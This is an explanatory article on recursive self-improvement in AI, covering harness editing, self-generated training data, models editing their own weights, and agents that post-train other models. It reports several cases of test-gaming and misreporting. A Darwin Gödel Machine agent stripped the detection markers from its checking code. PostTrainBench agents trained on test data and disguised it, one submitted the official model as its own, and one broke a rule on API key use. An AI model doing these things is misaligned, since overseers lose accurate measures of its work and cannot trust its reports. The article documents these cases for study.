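# From fine-tuning to retraining base models: how close self-improving AI is to an intelligence explosion

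## What can a self-improving AI system change about itself?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which improvements to an AI system make it better at producing further improvements. People use the phrase for a program that edits its own instructions, for a company whose AI systems write much of the code for their successors, and for a hypothetical runaway process in which machines far surpass human ability. These cases differ in how much each round of improvement can change, how long it takes, and how much it still depends on people. Much of the disagreement about the subject comes from treating them as the same thing.

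In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". This conclusion assumes that each machine's extra skill outweighs any extra difficulty in making the next one, though Good doesn't state that assumption in the passage.

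The term "recursive self-improvement" came later. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, with popularising it in the 2000s and plausibly with coining it. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky reserved the term for changes that expand a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on tasks. A chess program that trains against itself would not qualify, because it gets better at chess but not at making chess programs.

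*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process refers back to itself. No single program has to rewrite its own code. If one model helps a company's researchers build the next, and that model helps even more with the one after it, the process is a candidate for recursive self-improvement even though neither model altered itself.

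### The making of a language model

Most self-improving AI systems are language models with some code around them. A language model calculates how likely each possible next fragment of a text is. Its architecture is the design of its neural network, including which computations the network performs and how they are connected. Its weights are the numbers in the network, billions or more, that store what the model learned in training.

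The weights start out random. In pretraining, the long first training run, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text and other data. At each point the model predicts the next fragment, the training code compares the prediction with the real one, and a rule called the optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A learning-rate schedule sets how large the adjustments are at each stage. The optimiser, the schedule, the objective and the order of the data all affect the training dynamics, meaning how the weights change during training. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions or finish a task.

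Post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, turns the base model into something people can use. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the optimiser makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Both methods start from the pretrained weights.

The harness is the code around the finished model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes in the harness everything that turns a model into an agent, from the prompt to the rules for when to stop. An agent here is a model that acts, observes the outcome and acts again.

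Because these parts are made in order, changing one can mean redoing those that come after it. A new harness leaves the weights unchanged, but a new architecture usually requires the developer to repeat pretraining and then post-training, and often to adjust the harness.

### From prompts to base models

Revising a prompt or harness code is the easiest change. The system only needs to run the model on some trial tasks and compare results, which takes minutes or hours, and a person can read the edit and undo it. The gain can be large if the old harness used the model's abilities poorly or lacked a useful tool. But the model's weights don't change, so it doesn't learn as it would from training. Harness edits accumulate, and Chen and colleagues distinguish them from the smaller case of a model correcting its own draft, where the improvement is lost when the episode ends. *Compile Once, Run Cheap*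 (2026) notes that in research on software agents, "recursive self-improvement" now often means this kind of edit-and-test loop around a frozen model.

A system can make a deeper change by fine-tuning an existing model's weights on its own successful attempts or on new examples it writes. Depending on the model and the method, one run may take an afternoon on a single chip or days on a large cluster. The new behaviour then appears in every later use of the model. Side effects are harder to see than with an edited prompt, because nobody can tell what changed by reading the weights. Chen and colleagues add that the quality of the self-generated training signal limits the gain. They also report that it is unsettled whether post-training creates abilities or mostly brings out those the model already had from pretraining. If it mostly brings them out, a system that only repeated this step would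 stop improving once it had found them.

The post-training recipe is the procedure that produces such weight changes, including how to select examples, what to reward and how long to train. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives an example that shows the extra work needed to test changes at higher levels. An agent keeps failing because of missed tests. The system proposes a new rule for selecting training examples that favours corrected versions of those failures, and it can judge the rule only by doing a trial training run. It then proposes a change to the procedure that invents selection rules. To judge that change, it has to run trial improvement cycles and compare the resulting models under the same outside criteria and total budget. At each higher level, a single measurement requires a full run of the level below.

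Training code routinely updates many quantities as it runs, so it is easy to count too many of these updates as changes a system makes to itself. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a robotics paper, uses a stricter test. The training mechanism itself must change, such as its objective, update rule or curriculum, and the change must stay in force for later rounds.

The most fundamental changes are to the architecture and the dynamics of pretraining. Trained weights generally do not work in a network with a different architecture. However, engineers can preserve part of the earlier training by adding layers to a trained model, or by swapping one component and continuing training. A new optimiser or data order for pretraining leaves the architecture unchanged, but it affects what the base model learns only when someone pretrains again. Researchers limit the expense by testing ideas on small models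 first, but gains at small scale may disappear at full size.

In return, this step permits the widest change. It can alter what a base model can learn and how much computing power it needs to learn it. But large jumps are rare. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, names the Transformer as one of the few. The Transformer is the architecture behind all current frontier models. The essay says that such ideas arrive years apart, with incremental work in between.

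For large models the comparison looks roughly like this; the times are orders of magnitude and vary widely with the size of the model.

| What changes | Cost of testing one change | Wait for the result | What the change can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or harness | Running the model on trial tasks | Minutes to hours | How the system uses the weights it has |
| Weights of an existing model | One fine-tuning or reinforcement-learning run | Hours to days | Behaviour and skills built on the base model |
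| Post-training recipe | Several such runs | Days to weeks | Every model that later goes through the recipe |
| Architecture and pretraining dynamics | Many small pretraining runs, then a full-size one | Hours for a small trial, weeks to months at full size | What a base model can learn, and at what cost |

A loop that edits prompts can complete hundreds of rounds before a single full-size pretraining run finishes. Completing many rounds of prompt edits is not evidence that a system could retrain its base model at the same pace.

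Some things are not in the table, most importantly chips. In *Could AI ever build itself?* (Live Science, 2026), Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, said that a system cannot recursively improve itself unless it can also enhance its training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world. That is too strict as a definition, since better software on the same chips can also feed back into research, but it is more convincing as a warning about how far software alone could go.

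### Who sets the goal, does the work and judges the result

The depth of a change does not indicate how much of it the AI system was responsible for. A team can make a deep change, such as redesigning an architecture, without any AI help, while an unattended script can repeatedly make a shallow one, such as rewriting a prompt.

Chen and colleagues sort their papers, which date from 2024 to 2026, along two axes. One axis is what the system improves. In 393 papers the system improves its behaviour in deployment, mostly by revising its answers and editing its harness, and in 340 it improves the model itself through a training phase. Another 318 concern the evaluator, which decides whether one version is better than another, and 139 concern the research process as a whole. The remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety. The evaluator matters even though it isn't a separate stage in making a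 model, because a system that can loosen its own test can raise its score without getting better at anything.

The other axis is who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite approves changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers have a human on the loop and improve a system against a fixed, external standard. Few describe closed loops that also revise their own standard. The survey is a sample, sorted by keyword rules and a single annotator, and it covers work inside companies only if they publish it. That gap matters most for pretraining, because few outside the companies can afford a full-size run.

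Chen and colleagues note that both axes take the objective as given, so neither records who chose it. People still have most of the control over that choice. Anthropic describes a project in which Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Humans picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. Anthropic says that in its wider practice, too, people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. This is a developer's report on its own product, but outside observers reach a similar conclusion. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, finds no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

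A Chinese preprint of 10 September 2026, *The Last AI Built by Humans*, divides the handover of AI improvement from humans to AI into five levels. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, a system at the lowest level carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. Higher up, it chooses how to upgrade itself, then works out what new information or experience it needs, and adapts to changes after deployment. At the top, it keeps refining the methods of improvement themselves. The scale is useful for limiting claims. *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, for example, places its own loop on the first three levels and does not claim the fifth. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that a gradual handover may never produce an obvious "last" model built by humans.

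### Four claims under one name

Definitions of recursive self-improvement vary just as widely. Anthropic uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Cunningham and colleagues note that other definitions would fit almost any technology that has contributed to its own improvement, and they mostly use narrower terms. People use "recursive self-improvement" to make at least four separate claims.

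The weakest claim about self-improving AI is that AI helps with AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) count any use of AI that speeds up this research as help, in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In that sense, the claim is already true.

A much stronger claim is that AI research is fully automated, meaning that AI systems run the entire process. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this from automatability, which requires only that AI could, on its own and at equal cost, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers. A company with such a system might still employ human researchers because of regulation or slow adoption.

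Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. People could still be doing part of the research.

An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast, accelerating progress driven by AI improving AI. Toner and colleagues use the phrase in roughly this sense. Cunningham and colleagues define it more strictly, as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. No physical machine could do that, so the strict definition describes the behaviour of a model's equations. Acceleration alone doesn't meet it. If capabilities grew by 10 per cent one year, 15 the next, then 17.5, with the rate approaching but never passing 20, progress would speed up every year but capabilities would never become infinite.

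Good argued that an intelligence explosion would follow once machines could design machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that even full automation may not cause one, because new ideas may become harder to find or an input that machines cannot supply may limit progress. Whether the gains compound depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

Each AI model can help build a better one without progress continuing to speed up. Suppose a laboratory takes ten months to make each new model, with five spent writing code and five waiting for experiments and training runs. If the current model makes coding ten times faster, the next model takes five and a half months. If that model is a good enough programmer to cut coding time to almost nothing, the one after it takes five months. The first improvement nearly doubles the pace and the second adds a tenth, but further gains in programming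 skill can add almost nothing. To keep the pace rising, the models would also have to cut the waiting, perhaps by choosing better experiments and so needing fewer of them.

The same arithmetic applies to benchmark results. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has drafted a list of the tasks that make up AI research and development, grouped into six categories, so that researchers can match a rising benchmark score to the parts of the job it covers. In the invented laboratory, a perfect score in programming would cover half of the job.

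Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquires good judgement about what to research, "a conservative reading of our evidence still implies compounding acceleration", because each person would direct far more work than before. That would certainly make progress faster, but it would compound only if the next model again increased how much work each person can direct. The time people take to decide what to research, like the waiting time in the laboratory, could stop shrinking.

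## How far does a system get by rewriting its own prompts, code and weights?

Researchers have built AI systems that change the parts of themselves that take little compute to change. Some edit the harness around a model, and others fine-tune a model on examples it wrote itself. In November 2026, three groups reported having a model write new values directly into its own weights. All of these systems start with a finished model and keep its architecture, so their results give a fair idea of how much a system can improve without a new base model.

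### A coding agent that works on its own code

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a modern AI agent. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test and, borrowing from evolution, kept many variants of the agent at once.

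The system starts with a single, deliberately simple coding agent: a language model and a harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent's job is to fix software, and since its harness is also software, it can work on that too.

Each round begins with an archive of all earlier agents that still function. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and agents with few descendants, but any agent can be picked. A language model reads the logs of the parent's failed tasks and proposes one change, which the parent then makes to a copy of its own code. The child attempts a few benchmark tasks, and more if it does well. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored below its parent. Weaker agents are worth keeping because a change that doesn't help by itself can make a later one possible. When the researchers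 removed the archive and always built on the latest version, the gains were much smaller.

Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from open-source software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents added tools for viewing part of a file and replacing selected text, and began to write several solutions and pick the best. Human engineers had already built similar features into other coding agents, so part of the gain came from catching up with those agents.

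The language model's weights stayed fixed throughout. The improved harnesses also raised scores when the researchers used them with other language models, which suggests that the changes were not specific to one model.

Agents could exploit the benchmark to score well if the test was weak. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix a fault in which agents claimed to have run tools when they had not. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking code used to detect the fault.

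### Models that write their own training examples

Changing a model's weights takes a training signal, and the model can supply part of it. In *STaR* (2022), Eric Zelikman, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, and kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. Where the model failed, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They then fine-tuned the model on the reasoning they had kept and used the improved model to write the next set. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original weights, to avoid overfitting.

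Unlike STaR, the method that Weizhe Yuan, Richard Yuanzhe Pang and colleagues describe in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) needs no answer key. The model wrote several replies to each request, graded them and trained to prefer the ones it had graded highly. Its replies beat GPT-4 Turbo's in 10 per cent of comparisons after one round and 20 per cent after three. However, another language model judged those comparisons, and a model that grades its own replies may reward its own mistakes.

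SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT presented in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), goes further, because the model learns how to write its training material. It works through two nested loops:

1. In the inner loop, the model reads something new and writes a "self-edit". This can be a list of facts that follow from a passage, or a choice of training settings such as the learning rate. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit and tests the copy.
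2. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning rewards the model for self-edits that produced better copies. Over many trials the model learns to write more useful ones.

The researchers first tested whether a model with 7 billion weights could absorb a passage and then answer questions without seeing it. The model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly before any training and 33.5 per cent after training on the passage itself. Training on its own self-edits raised this to 47.0 per cent, slightly above the 46.3 per cent it reached with material written by the much larger GPT-4.1. SEAL therefore matched GPT-4.1 at writing training material for this model, but the test did not compare their general abilities.

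The other test, on visual puzzles, produced the 72.5 per cent success rate cited in press reports such as El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025). Without the outer loop, self-edits succeeded 20 per cent of the time. The sample was small, with five self-edits for each of eight puzzles, and the researchers had chosen puzzles that the model could solve with the right training settings.

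When the researchers applied SEAL's self-edits one after another, performance on earlier tasks fell as new updates overwrote what the model had learned, El Español reported. This problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, occurs because the same weights are used for many tasks, and fine-tuning adjusts them only to reduce the error on the new examples. Mixing in old examples helps, but the developer has to know which old skills to protect. In its main experiments, SEAL avoided the problem by discarding the adapted weights after each episode, so the model kept its skill at writing self-edits but lost the facts it had learned from them.

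Self-made data can also degrade a model when nothing gets overwritten. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text written by the one before. Rare patterns disappeared first, and eventually the text became repetitive and strange. This is partly due to sampling. If a model uses a certain expression in one sentence out of a thousand, and its successor trains on 500 of the model's sentences, there is a 61 per cent chance that the successor never sees the expression, which makes it unlikely to pass it on.

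Keeping human-written data in the training data greatly reduces this decay, as does filtering the model's output with an outside check. The answer key in STaR is such a check, though it lets through faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Checks like this are easy to find for maths and code, but much harder to find for an essay or a research plan.

### Models that edit weights without training

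Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights using gradients, which give the direction to move each one. In weight-space programming, a language model instead reads the weights as data and writes a short program that changes some of them.

Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, introduced the idea in a blog post of 2 November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model from Alibaba with 0.8 billion weights. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* that Astra could run the small model on practice problems in up to 50 rounds. Astra found that the small model had repeated itself until it ran out of space in 85 of its first 96 answers.

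Astra traced the repetition to two of the model's layers. Each layer adds to a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which represents the text so far. A "direction" is a particular pattern across that list, and here one direction went with getting stuck. If *u* is the direction, written as a vector of length one, and *W* is the matrix through which a layer writes to the hidden state, a program can weaken the pattern by replacing *W* with

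*W* − α*uu*ᵀ*W*

With α = 1 the layer can't write anything along *u*, and with α = 0.05 it writes 5 per cent less in that direction. What it writes at right angles to *u* stays the same.

Astra's edit changed 0.016 per cent of the weights. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, and the share of maths answers it left unfinished fell from 93 to 33 per cent. Its score on an instruction-following test nearly tripled. But when Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely repeats itself, the MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8 to 7.7 per cent. The researchers concluded that this kind of editing can remove an obstacle to an ability the model already has, but may not be able to create a new ability.

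In this experiment a strong model repaired a much weaker one. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved, also cautioned in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* that Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing.

Three preprints then tested whether a model could edit itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights. In each session the model received its own weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems and a Python workspace that blocked gradients. It could run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems. In the more successful of two set-ups, the surrounding software also tested the finished edit on practice problems hidden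 from the model, and the model then submitted or withdrew the edit.

Eight sessions of this kind led to three submitted edits and five withdrawals. The best edit, which happened to come from the last session, raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on 490 new problems, with eight answers per problem. Another gained 4.0 points, and the third edit's gain was not statistically significant. The scores of the model in use only improved over the eight sessions, as Fan and colleagues write, but every session started again from the original weights, so the best version doesn't contain the earlier improvements.

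The winning edit raised one setting by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer. These layers store earlier text in a memory of fixed size, and the setting helps determine how quickly old content fades. After the edit, fewer answers hit the length limit. As in the MIT experiment, much of the gain came from getting the model to finish its answers. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering.

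Fan and colleagues also tested whether the 27-billion-parameter model could find a fault with a known cause. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with strong random noise, after which the copy solved nothing. The model found the damaged matrix, which contained a value 1,397 times the typical size, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. Accuracy recovered to 33.0 per cent, against 58.5 per cent for the undamaged model. Capping the damaged matrix alone would have raised accuracy to 55.0 per cent, so capping the other 19 did harm. The fault was probably far easier to spot than an ordinary weakness in a trained model.

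Smaller models in the same family failed at both tasks. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit. Those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their own weights, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. One session per task for each smaller model is weak evidence for that, but the methods recorded in the logs clearly differed. The smaller models guessed, while the largest measured its hidden states and dropped edits that failed its tests.

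In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), the edits do build on one another. In each generation of the method, SELFWRITE, the current model, which again has 27 billion weights, answers 500 new maths problems four times each and reviews its right and wrong answers. It then proposes eight edits in separate sessions. The surrounding software tests each edit on 500 hidden problems and merges the best one if it improves the score. The merged model writes the edits for the next generation.

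After five generations, accuracy on a separate test set had risen from 76.30 to 77.75 per cent, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. On the hidden problems used for selection, the gains by generation were 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 points. The third generation's gain was only two answers in 2,000, which could easily be luck, and the fifth produced nothing worth merging. The total gain on the selection problems was 2.50 points, compared with 1.45 on the test set. It is normal for gains to shrink somewhat on new problems when a method picks the best of several candidates on one set. Zhang and Li also supplied part of the idea, since their instructions to the model suggest comparing hidden states on right and wrong answers and removing the difference.

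*Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the 0.8-billion-parameter model Astra had repaired can also improve itself. The model is given some of its own weights and proposes simple changes, such as multiplying a block of numbers by a constant. The surrounding software tests each change on practice problems and keeps it if the number of correct answers rises by enough. The best run raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 11.8 to 62.2 per cent. The best MATH-500 score rose from 7.0 to 32.2 per cent, and one edit to only 16 numbers more than tripled the score on that test.

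These were the best of many runs. Runs that the researchers had picked in advance gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500. Those gains are still large, given that the model's edits showed little understanding of what it was changing. Fewer than 4 per cent of its proposals were kept. When the weights were listed in layer order, 62 per cent of its usable edits were to the first layer. Its explanation for one successful edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from an answer to a maths problem.

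Ling and colleagues then replaced the model's proposals with random ones. On GSM8K, random search did about as well as the model, scoring 32.8 per cent against 31.9 under the same conditions. On MATH-500, random search found nothing with the same budget, while the model reached 17.3 per cent. The model's proposals were therefore somewhat better than chance on one of the two tests. The comparison does not cover the highest-scoring runs, which listed the weights differently.

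Random changes can work because the original model left about 90 per cent of its answers unfinished, and almost any change that breaks its repetition helps. The same experiment also explains how a 0.8-billion-parameter model succeeded where models five and ten times larger had broken themselves. In Self-WSP the software rejects bad edits, whereas Fan and colleagues left more of that judgement to the model.

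The four weight-editing experiments used different tests, so their scores are not directly comparable.

| Experiment | Model that writes the edits | Best result on new maths problems | Does the edited model write the next edit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, editing a 0.8-billion model | 7.9% to 48.1% | No |
| Fan and colleagues | A 27-billion model, editing a copy of itself | 57.2% to 63.8% | No |
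| Zhang and Li | A 27-billion model, editing itself | 76.30% to 77.75% | Yes |
| Ling and colleagues | A 0.8-billion model, editing itself | 7.0% to 32.2% | Yes |

Directly editing a model's weights has not shown a clear advantage over fine-tuning. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), leading models edited weaker ones to perform a task from sixteen examples. The edits did about as well as fine-tuning, but they relied partly on the editors' prior knowledge of the task. When the editors could use only the examples, only the strongest stayed close to fine-tuning. According to the paper, the method "adds legibility, not accuracy", meaning that a person can read the program and see what it changed.

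### What a new base model would change

All the methods above work within a fixed architecture. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026), which covers models with 0.8 billion and 9 billion weights, bars the editor from changing the architecture or the layers that turn text into numbers and back. Fan and colleagues set similar rules. Even without such rules, editing weights only changes existing numbers, so it can't add a layer or give a linear-attention layer a larger memory. Designing a new base model removes this limit, and new pretraining can also supply knowledge and skills that the old model lacked. The Gemma result suggests that this matters a great deal once the easy faults are gone.

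Training a new base model would also repair the damage from forgetting. Pretraining can mix old and new material throughout the run, so the model doesn't learn one subject and then overwrite it with the next. But forgetting can return when the developer later adds new skills one at a time.

Retraining from random weights would not remove errors from self-made data. If the old model wrote part of the new pretraining set, its mistakes and omissions could affect everything built on the new base. Someone would still need a way to check the data that doesn't depend on the model that wrote it.

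A new base model would not solve the problem of a narrow score either. The Darwin Gödel Machine selected for coding because its tests measured coding, and the three self-editing experiments selected for maths answers that a program could mark. Designers of a base model also need a score, whether the error in predicting text or a set of benchmarks, and skills it doesn't measure can get worse unnoticed. Designers also get far fewer chances to correct the score, because full-size trials are slow.

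Switching to a new base model would lose some of the earlier gains. A good harness or a well-checked set of training examples can carry over, but an edit to particular weights generally can't, because the new model's weights store information differently. Astra's edit would also have nothing to fix if the new model didn't repeat itself. A system that improves itself mainly by editing weights would have to start its search again with each new base model.

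## Can AI agents take over the fine-tuning of another model?

A loop that kept replacing its base model would have to repeat post-training each time. At companies, this work normally takes a team of researchers weeks. During 2026, several groups tested whether an AI agent could do it instead. In SEAL, the model wrote training examples and picked settings, but a program built by the researchers did everything else. In most of the newer tests, the agent gets a base model and a target score and has to build the rest itself.

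The agent first has to find or write training data and choose a method, such as fine-tuning on examples or reinforcement learning. It then runs the training, works out why a run failed or a score stayed low, and decides which checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) to keep. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is more than a coding problem, because the agent also has to keep training jobs stable and track its experiments over many hours.

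### One run from start to finish

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a condensed log of one such run. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had ten hours and one Nvidia H100 chip to improve Gemma-3-4B, a Google base model with about 4 billion weights. The goal was a higher score on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in which a model completes short Python functions.

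The agent wrote a task list, checked the clock and tested the base model on 20 problems. The model solved none of them. The agent then searched the web for programming examples and wrote a training script. The script used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. It also removed any example containing one of more than 70 function names from HumanEval, so that the model wouldn't train on the test.

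The agent set the first training run to go through 203,178 examples twice, but the run was only 38 per cent done when it hit a time limit after nearly six hours. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and a single pass. That run finished, but the test software couldn't load the saved model. Gemma 3 also handles images, and the settings file for them was missing. The agent identified the cause and downloaded the file. The model then solved 28.7 per cent of 150 problems, and a last run on 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3 per cent. The attempt took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for Opus 4.5.

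The agent did every part of the job without help, although it lost more than half its time to a run whose length it could have estimated beforehand. It also compared its checkpoints on most of the final test problems, which probably inflated the result a little.

Base models can often solve a problem but give the answer in a form that the scoring software rejects, so the rise from zero doesn't mean that the model learned to program in nine hours. When Rank and colleagues gave four base models, including Gemma-3-4B, a few worked examples in the prompt, the models' average HumanEval score rose from 12.8 to 31.5 per cent without any training.

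### Scores and cheating on PostTrainBench

PostTrainBench sets this task for four small base models and seven benchmarks, which cover school and competition maths, programming, science questions, calls to software functions, creative writing and health advice. The agent gets ten hours on one H100 for each of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark. It can search the web and use any method, but it must not train on test questions, alter the scoring code or substitute another model. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to benchmarks where official post-training adds fewer points.

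The human-made baseline is the post-trained versions released by the base models' own developers, which average 51.1 per cent. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2 per cent, up from 7.5 per cent for the base models. Simply adding worked examples to the prompt raised the base models' score to 18.1 per cent, a gain about two thirds as large as Opus 4.6's.

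This baseline is hard to match because developers use thousands of chip-hours for post-training. However, they want a model to be good at many things, while each agent trained its model for a single test. On function calls, GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version.

Later agents have come closer to the official versions. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November preprint, gives results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score from 4.5 to 36.5 per cent, while the official version scores 44.8. That closes 79 per cent of the gap. Opus 4.6 closed 36 per cent at launch, but that figure averages all four base models. Sol's version beat the official one on function calls and nearly matched it on science questions. In creative writing, it scored 13.6 per cent, against 49.2 for the official version.

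A more elaborate harness does not always help. *EvoMaster* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared a research harness of the same name with three others on ten benchmarks, all running GPT-5.4. The EvoMaster harness did best on every benchmark except PostTrainBench, where it scored 13.8 per cent and OpenAI's Codex harness scored 15.9 per cent.

Some agents broke the rules. Rank and colleagues used a language model to audit the agents' code and gave any flagged run the base model's score. One round of audits flagged 23 runs, from five agents, for training on test material. Twelve of these were among Opus 4.6's 84 runs, and in one case it had renamed functions copied from the test, which made the copying harder to spot. After several failed attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of the model as its own work. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it must not use an OpenAI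 access key to generate training data, but hours later it used one for that purpose. By then the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could read.

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6 per cent and had no flagged runs. Even so, a system that trained its own successors would need an audit that its agents couldn't get around.

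### Four rounds on a 30-billion-parameter model

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a job closer to what companies do. The Amazon team used a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Nemotron family, clusters of chips and several weeks of computing. They entered a public contest in which models solve logic puzzles by working out a hidden rule, such as how one string of bits turns into another.

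The agents began with a reference stack that people had built, consisting of the starting weights, a data pipeline, and the code for training and evaluation. This stack scored 0.80 on the contest's public leaderboard before the agents changed anything.

In each of four rounds, the system copied the stack eight times and gave each copy to an identical agent. One agent kept the original recipe, to show how much scores vary by chance. The other seven each tried a different kind of change, such as to the mix of training data or the learning-rate schedule. They edited the code, launched the training, fixed failures and tested several checkpoints. The agents kept no memory between rounds. A collecting agent summarised all the results, and a "meta agent" used the summary to rewrite the search instructions for the next round, including the recommended settings and a list of approaches that had failed.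 Each round started from the original stack.

Shi and colleagues had first tried separate agents for data, training and evaluation, which built on one another's unfinished work as a human team would. They think this failed because unnoticed side effects accumulated along with the intended changes, so the results of different recipes were no longer comparable. Starting from the same stack each time avoided this problem.

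| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 | Nothing yet; this is the human-written recipe |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Adjusted basic training settings |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Combined the improvements and measured random variation |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | Pushed up the internal score, mainly on equation puzzles |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | Rebalanced the data and reweighted the score for choosing checkpoints |

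The final model came eighth among about 4,000 entries, and the best entry had 0.87.

The internal score, which the system calculated on its own test puzzles, stopped being a good guide to the leaderboard score in the third round. Equation puzzles looked like the model's main weakness, so the agents concentrated on them and raised that part of the internal score from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When a follow-up experiment gave equation puzzles less weight in training, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The meta agent concluded that equation puzzles were not holding the model back. For the fourth round, it asked for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score.

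Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. But they had given the meta agent rules that it could not edit, which made the leaderboard the final authority and directed the agent to monitor the gap between the two scores. Without that outside score, the 0.93 would have looked like a breakthrough. The agents found out where the internal score was misleading, but people had already decided which score to trust.

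The system checked the leaderboard between rounds, so part of the gain in the final score may come from fitting that test. The last two rounds added only 0.01 each, and Shi and colleagues ran the campaign only once. They also applied the system to Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion parameters. The process finished, but there were no human entries at those sizes for comparison.

### Why agents get stuck

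*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,338 PostTrainBench runs to see what agents do when results are disappointing. It distinguishes improving a plan, for instance by fixing bugs or tuning the learning rate, from changing it, for instance by moving from fine-tuning on examples to reinforcement learning. Of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs, only 74, or 2.1 per cent, involved a change of plan. The initial plan depended more on the agent than on the task. Agents in Anthropic's Claude Code harness mostly fine-tuned all the weights, while those in Codex mostly trained a small set of added weights.

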